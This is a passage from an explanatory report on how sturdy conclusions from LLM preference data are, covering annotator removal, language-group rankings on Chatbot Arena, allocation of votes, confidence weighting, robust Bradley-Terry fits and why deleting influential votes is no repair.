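Among 97 annotators, none of the traits tested as predictors of inconsistency had more than a small effect, so a recruiter could not have used them to screen out inconsistent people in advance. The traits were race, sex, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use and several psychological measures. Being female, for instance, was associated with a ratio 0.044 higher, against a typical value of about 0.87, and the difference was not significant at the 5% level.

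In their model, the topic appears to matter more than the annotator. Differences between topics accounted for about half of the variance not explained by the traits, and differences between annotators for about a tenth. The annotators also didn't divide into a reliable group and an unreliable one. If most people are consistent on some topics and erratic on others, removing whole annotators is a crude remedy because it also discards their consistent judgments.

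### Discarding noise or discarding a voice

An analyst can remove an annotator to test a conclusion and then put them back, but a developer who removes one permanently needs a reason. Coyne's three models of what annotators are for lead to different reasons.

If annotators are meant to apply the designers' judgement, those who keep disagreeing with the designers are doing the job badly and can be removed. OpenAI roughly followed this approach in 2022, when it tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Anthropic did not filter workers by agreement that year. It banned only a few whose work was very poor, and hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less checking.

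If annotators supply evidence, the effect of removing one depends on the question they are answering. A question about a medication dose has a right answer, so removing someone who keeps getting doses wrong removes noise. On Coyne's account, whether it is offensive to quote a slur from a popular song depends on what the community thinks. A minority view is then part of what the developer is trying to measure, and removing an annotator who holds it biases the result.

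If annotators have authority as representatives of the public, removing them for their opinions is like striking voters off a register. Coyne would give annotators this role in political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should refuse to take a stance. Coyne also warns that developers defeat their own purpose if they claim to represent the public but select annotators because they agree with the company.

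By this reasoning, the PluriHarms filter is hard to justify without knowing why the removed annotators were more permissive. If they misread the prompts, removing them corrects a mistake. But if they think adults should get frank answers about dangerous subjects, removing them makes the data stricter by excluding their opinion, and the result is described as more consistent.

Counting how many annotators must be removed to change a conclusion doesn't show whether a developer should rely on those annotators, but it can show when that question is urgent. If removing two of a hundred annotators changes a verdict about harm, the developer should find out why those two answered as they did before deciding.

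### Groups that rank models differently

People can also join or leave in groups, which can change a ranking even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose model A wins 53% of the votes against model B on English prompts and 46% on the rest. The share of non-English prompts on Chatbot Arena rose from 24% to 44%. That shift would have lowered A's share of all votes from 51.3% to 49.9%, putting B ahead.

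Moondra and colleagues looked for differences of this kind in the Arena release, which covers 52 models and 116 languages. They fitted separate Bradley-Terry rankings to groups of votes defined by language, language family and type of task, and compared them with the ranking from all votes. The five models ranked highest overall moved by 5 to 14 places on average between language families. Grok-4, one of those five, ranked last in votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew.

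They argue that the overall ranking hides several groups with clear but conflicting preferences. Part of their evidence is that about 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that each is offset by an opposite vote on the same pair of models. But cancellation is normal when models are close in quality. If everybody has the same tastes and the better model wins 64% of the time, 72% of votes still cancel.

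They also found five rankings that together cover over 96% of the votes, where a vote is covered if at least one of the five gives the winner a high enough chance of winning. The overall ranking covers 21% at the same threshold. This test is generous, because a random ranking with large score gaps predicts about half of all votes confidently and correctly, so five unrelated ones would cover 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. Two rankings in exactly opposite orders, also with large gaps, would cover every vote. The 96% is therefore poor evidence that voters fall into five groups.

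The rankings by language are more convincing, though many come from little data. Moondra and colleagues accepted groups with as few as 50 votes, while 52 models form 1,326 pairs. With so few votes, some models will have only wins or only losses, and their scores can become extreme. In one example from the paper, on Italian creative writing, the fit ranks four models although no vote connects one pair of them to the other. Randomly chosen groups of votes had smaller score gaps than the language groups, which suggests that small samples aren't the whole explanation, provided the random groups were equally small.

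Even if rankings really differ between languages, the speakers may not differ in values. Arabic speakers may rank Grok-4 low because it writes worse Arabic, and English speakers might agree if they could read it. In that case, the overall ranking averages over different tasks as well as different people. The release also doesn't identify voters, so we can't tell from language labels whether a group's ranking reflects many people or a few very active ones.

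Removing annotators or groups also can't reveal preferences that a dataset never recorded. If both responses in every comparison are long and cautious, an annotator who wants short, blunt answers can't choose one, and removing that person would change almost nothing. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) argues that existing data collection methods miss some preferences, and introduces Community Alignment, a dataset meant to represent a wider range.

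## Which ways of collecting and reporting preference data make conclusions sturdier?

In published tests on preference data, only one remedy has increased the number of deletions needed to change a conclusion. When Huang and colleagues ranked models by confidence interval instead of exact score, changing first place took more deletions on four of seven datasets. Researchers have also tested larger groups of annotators and better ways to choose comparisons, but they measured accuracy, repeatability or the width of confidence intervals, not how many deletions would change the conclusion.

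### Expert annotators and chosen prompts

Huang and colleagues think MT-bench's expert annotators and carefully written questions probably explain why its first place was the hardest to overturn. But MT-bench also compares different models from Chatbot Arena. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) lists GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. These models differ greatly in strength, while the top two on Chatbot Arena were versions of the same product.

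The top model's lead on MT-bench was therefore much larger than the lead on Chatbot Arena, which was about 0.005. If the six MT-bench models were equally strong and met equally often, each of the 92 deletions would have narrowed the lead by at least 0.0015, which implies a lead of about 0.14 or more. The figure would be larger if the models were not equally strong.

Two results suggest that the annotators were not the main reason first place on MT-bench was hard to change. When AI judges replaced the experts, changing first place still required removing 1.67% of the comparisons, more than six times the share for the sturdiest Arena dataset. With the experts' judgements, Oyarhoseini and colleagues had to delete only 13 comparisons, or 0.4% of the data, to swap second and third place, compared with 92 to change first place. The experts and questions were the same in both cases, so the difference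 must come mainly from the models.

No published experiment seems to have changed only the annotators and then counted deletions. Jha came closest by replacing crowdworkers with experts, which left the order of six models unchanged. Experts also disagree with each other. In *DashArena* (Wang and Deng, 2026), a benchmark of AI-built data dashboards, six people with dashboard design experience judged 100 pairs. Three people judged each pair, and all three agreed on only 52 of the pairs.

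The case for choosing prompts is stronger in theory, because some prompts separate models better than others. If 51% of people prefer A's answers on everyday prompts and 60% prefer them on hard mathematics, the share of votes an analyst must delete to erase A's lead rises from 2% to 20%. Huang and colleagues recommend filtering out uninformative prompts but have not tested the idea. They note that common topics on Chatbot Arena include poetry and film recommendations, where preferences are subjective.

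However, the ranking then applies only to the prompts that remain. Someone who wants help with poems learns little from a ranking based on mathematics. And if a site picks prompts after seeing which model wins on each, it can control which model ranks first.

Selecting comparisons carefully has made reward models more accurate. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a starting set barely improved accuracy, while adding checked ones improved it steadily. Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the human part of the work, so a reward model can score well on benchmarks and still depend heavily on a few people.

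### More prompts, or more judgements per prompt?

A project that can afford B judgements can show N prompts to K people each, as long as N × K = B. If the judgements on a prompt are independent, the uncertainty in A's average share of the votes is

variance = (K × variance between prompts + variance within prompts) / B

For a fixed number of votes, collecting one judgement per prompt is best for estimating an average win rate, because collecting more per prompt means covering fewer prompts, which increases the error from variation between prompts. If model A's chance of beating model B averages 50% and varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, spreading 10,000 votes over 10,000 prompts gives a standard error of 0.5 points. Collecting ten votes on each of 1,000 prompts gives 0.78 points.

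In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) also found, using real ratings of machine translation, that rating each document once gave more repeatable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. They had three professional translators mark the errors in every document, then drew many smaller simulated studies from the results. They measured repeatability by how often all the significant differences between systems in one simulated study pointed the same way in another.

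Their data also show why a single judgement can be enough. Two translators' rankings had an average Kendall's τ of only 0.29 on single English–Chinese documents, but 0.85 over all the documents they shared, because much of the disagreement about individual documents averaged out.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, conclude that collecting more ratings per item is often better than rating more items, but their results depend on the measure used. They simulated a model that answers as people do and a slightly worse one, then checked how often a fixed number of ratings identified the better model. The table shows an example with 2,500 ratings, based on a dataset of toxic comments. One measure compares only the most common label for each item, and the other compares the proportions of all labels.

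| Items | Ratings per item | Better model wins, most common label | Better model wins, full proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1 | 86% | 86% |
| 500 | 5 | 70% | 78% |
| 100 | 25 | 56% | 77% |
| 25 | 100 | 41% | 82% |
| 10 | 250 | 23% | 87% |

Collecting more ratings per item only made results worse for the most common label, while for the full proportions of labels, 250 ratings per item did about as well as one. A leaderboard estimates an average preference, so repeated votes on the same prompt add little. But a developer needs repeated votes to find out which prompts divide people, because a single vote can't show disagreement.

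Turning repeated votes into majority labels can also make a result look sturdier than it is. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B on every prompt. If 3,000 prompts get one vote each, A leads by 1,800 to 1,200, and reversing the result takes 601 deletions, or 20% of the data. If 1,000 prompts get three votes each, A wins the majority on about 648. An analyst who can delete only whole prompts must remove 297 of them, about 30%, to reverse the result. But deleting one vote from a two-to-one majority makes it a tie, so deleting 297 single votes, under 10% of the data, is enough. If the project counts the votes separately instead, reversing the result still takes 601 deletions.

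### More annotators for the same number of votes

Limiting how many votes each person can cast raises the minimum number of people whose removal could reverse a conclusion. Suppose A leads B by 200 votes out of 10,000. If 100 people cast 100 votes each, removing three people could put B ahead. If 1,000 people cast ten votes each, putting B ahead would require removing at least 21 people, however one-sided their votes are. Riley and colleagues also recommend giving raters equal workloads, because doing so made rankings more repeatable.

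The analysis also has to account for who gave which rating. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation based on a dataset in which 123 people all rated the safety of the same 350 conversations. A comparison of two models on 5,000 ratings had a p-value of 0.019 when the simulation drew new raters for each conversation, and 0.045 when it used one set of raters throughout, which preserves each person's habits. In another dataset, where the same people rated comments in batches of 20, preserving the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

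More annotators may also improve reward models. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on users' replies to a chatbot's answers instead of on paired comparisons. With dataset size held equal, models trained on data from ten times as many users consistently scored higher on a standard test. More users probably also brought a wider range of topics, so the variety of people may not explain the whole gain. The researchers measured accuracy, but not how many users they could remove before a choice reversed.

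Their work gives an example of a few labels strongly affecting how a reward model scores refusals. They corrected about 572 labels, 0.3% of the data, where a user had complained about a justified refusal. Without those corrections, the reward model's accuracy fell from 90% to 29% on prompts that called for a refusal, and rose from 72% to 97% on harmless prompts that called for a helpful answer.

### Choosing the next comparison

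A site can also choose which models to compare next so that each new vote reduces uncertainty as much as possible. Let d be a column with 1 for model A, −1 for model B and 0 for the rest. The variance of the gap between them is about dᵀH⁻¹d, where H is the information matrix from the Bradley-Terry fit. A new vote on the pair described by x reduces that variance by about

p(1 − p)(dᵀH⁻¹x)² / (1 + p(1 − p)xᵀH⁻¹x)

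The formula doesn't depend on the result of the vote, so the site can calculate it before the vote. In the earlier example, where A and B had each played C 100 times but had never met, one vote between A and B would reduce the variance of their gap by 3%, while another vote between A and C would reduce it by 0.5%.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested this approach by using 12 extra votes to narrow one model's confidence interval. They compared it with choosing random pairs and with Chatbot Arena's method, which favours pairs where the result is uncertain. Choosing votes by their influence beat the Arena method on six of seven datasets, but the gains were small. At best, it narrowed the interval by 0.72%, compared with 0.54% for the Arena method and 0.01% for random pairs. On the seventh dataset, the Arena method narrowed it more, by 0.39% compared with 0.28%. They simulated the votes, with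 the higher-scoring model always winning, and did not measure drop counts.

The annotation budget may affect which method works best. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that choosing pairs by expected information worked well when annotations were scarce. With an almost unlimited budget, a method based on the Borda and Copeland voting rules gave better rankings than choosing pairs at random.

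Collecting more votes on a specific pair of models should raise the drop count if there is a real gap between them. In the earlier example of a site with 1.7 million votes, A led B by 0.1, each had 26,000 comparisons, and reversing their order required deleting about 1,200 votes. Doubling the comparisons for those two models would add only 3% to the site's votes. If the gap stayed at 0.1, the drop count would double to about 2,400. If the new votes narrowed the gap, the count could fall instead.

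Weighting can undo some of this benefit. Arena's published method gives extra weight to votes on rarely shown pairs, so deleting one of those votes has a larger effect on the results.

### Confidence ratings

Huang and colleagues suggest asking voters how confident they are and giving confident votes more weight. They have not tested this, and it could raise or lower the drop count. Suppose A leads B by 53 votes to 47, and each unsure vote counts as half a vote. The table shows two ways these 100 votes might split between confident and unsure.

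| Confident votes, A to B | Unsure votes, A to B | Weighted lead | Deletions to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 to 12 | 25 to 35 | 11 | 12 |
| 20 to 20 | 33 to 27 | 3 | 4 |

Without weights, the answer is seven deletions in both cases. Confidence ratings help only if confident people agree with each other more than unsure people do. They clearly don't on some pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where people strongly prefer opposite responses. Both datasets record the strength of preferences, so researchers could test the idea without collecting new data.

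Evidence that clear preferences help comes from simulation. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) trained networks on artificial comparisons with different amounts of noise. With cleaner comparisons, the networks made better choices and results varied less between runs. The researchers knew the true rewards in that experiment. With real annotators, stated confidence may be a poor guide to whether other people would agree.

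### Limiting the pull of upset votes

A different fitting method can reduce the effect of a single surprising vote. One option is to assume that a small share ε of votes are coin tosses, perhaps because people clicked the wrong button:

P(i beats j) = ε/2 + (1 − ε) / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

In an ordinary fit, a win that had a 2% chance of happening pulls on the scores with a force of 0.98. Setting ε to 5% reduces that force to 0.42, because the fit then treats the vote as a likely accident. The force of a win between equal models hardly changes, falling from 0.50 to 0.48.

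This fit is biased when the upsets are real. If a weak model genuinely wins 5% of its votes against a strong one, the fit treats half of those wins as accidents and estimates a gap of 3.6 instead of 2.9. If a strong model often fails on easy prompts, the fit would treat many of those failures as accidents too.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues mention estimators of this kind only as future work. The Huber loss raised most drop counts in the aid programme data, but those came from linear regressions. Halving the influence of upsets would also make first place on Chatbot Arena only slightly sturdier. With a gap of 0.005, reversing the order of the top two models might take four or five deletions instead of two.

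Adding an imaginary win and loss to every model's record is more useful for new models, but it also biases scores. It lowers the score of the model with 30 wins and one loss from 3.40 to 2.74, even when no data is deleted.

### Ranks, tiers and drop counts

Grouping models with overlapping confidence intervals into tiers avoids naming a single winner when the data can't separate the top two, but the overlaps don't always produce separate tiers. If A's interval overlaps B's, and B's overlaps C's, but A's lies entirely above C's, then B is tied with two models that aren't tied with each other. Tiers also grow when data are scarce, so a site with very few votes could put almost every model in first place.

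Wang and Deng's leaderboard reports uncertainty in a useful way, although an AI judge supplied its 3,325 comparisons. They calculated uncertainty intervals by resampling whole tasks, because comparisons on the same task share the same data and instructions. GPT-5.5 ranked first, but its interval overlapped that of the dashboards made by people. They also refitted the ranking 300 times, each time on a random sample of 100 of the 120 tasks. The same system came first every time, and the top three always contained the same systems. Closely matched systems in the middle were harder to separate.

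That test is fairly easy to pass, because each sample leaves out only a sixth of the tasks. A leader 1.4 standard errors ahead would pass all 300 trials about three times in four, even though a lead that small is not statistically significant by the usual standard. A site whose visitors each cast several votes could resample people in the same way if it records who they are.

A drop count adds information that tiers and intervals don't provide. For the models with 26,000 comparisons each, a site could report that A leads B by 0.10, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.13, and that deleting about 1,200 of the 52,000 votes involving either model reverses their order. The site should also label the 1,200 as an upper bound. If the data identify annotators, it could also report how many of them an analyst would have to remove to reverse the order.

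Combining such measures into one number hides important differences, such as how secure first place is. Oyarhoseini and colleagues average three robustness scores for each dataset, covering first place, confidence intervals and the overall order. Chatbot Arena and MT-bench have almost the same average, 0.656 and 0.662, but their scores for first place are 0.001 and 0.048.

### Why deleting the influential votes is no repair

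If a site deletes the votes that a search has found to decide a ranking, it favours the runner-up, whether or not anything is wrong with those votes, because the search selects votes that support the current order.

The ranking after votes are deleted may be even more fragile than the original. In the earlier tally of 53 votes to 47, deleting seven of A's votes puts B ahead by one. Deleting two of B's votes then puts A back in front. An analyst who keeps "cleaning" the data this way can stop whenever the model they prefer is ahead, and confidence intervals calculated afterwards would be misleading.

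Deleting every upset, regardless of which model lost, causes a different error. If A beats C nine times in ten, removing C's wins leaves A undefeated against C and exaggerates the gap between them.

A site can safely exclude votes under a rule that doesn't depend on which model won. Chatbot Arena, for example, discards votes from people who already knew the models' names. One of the two decisive votes on Arena involved a response that broke off mid-word. If Arena's operators think such comparisons are unfair, they should exclude all of them, including those the complete response won.

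Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest that a site should respond to influential votes by collecting more data, delaying an update or reporting the ranking more cautiously, but should not treat a vote's influence as evidence that it is invalid. If the site collects more data by showing only the runner-up's upset losses to new people, most of them will probably prefer the runner-up's response, because upsets are unusual by definition. The runner-up would then rise even if it were the worse model. To avoid this, the site would have to recheck the leader's upset losses as well, or a random sample of all the votes.
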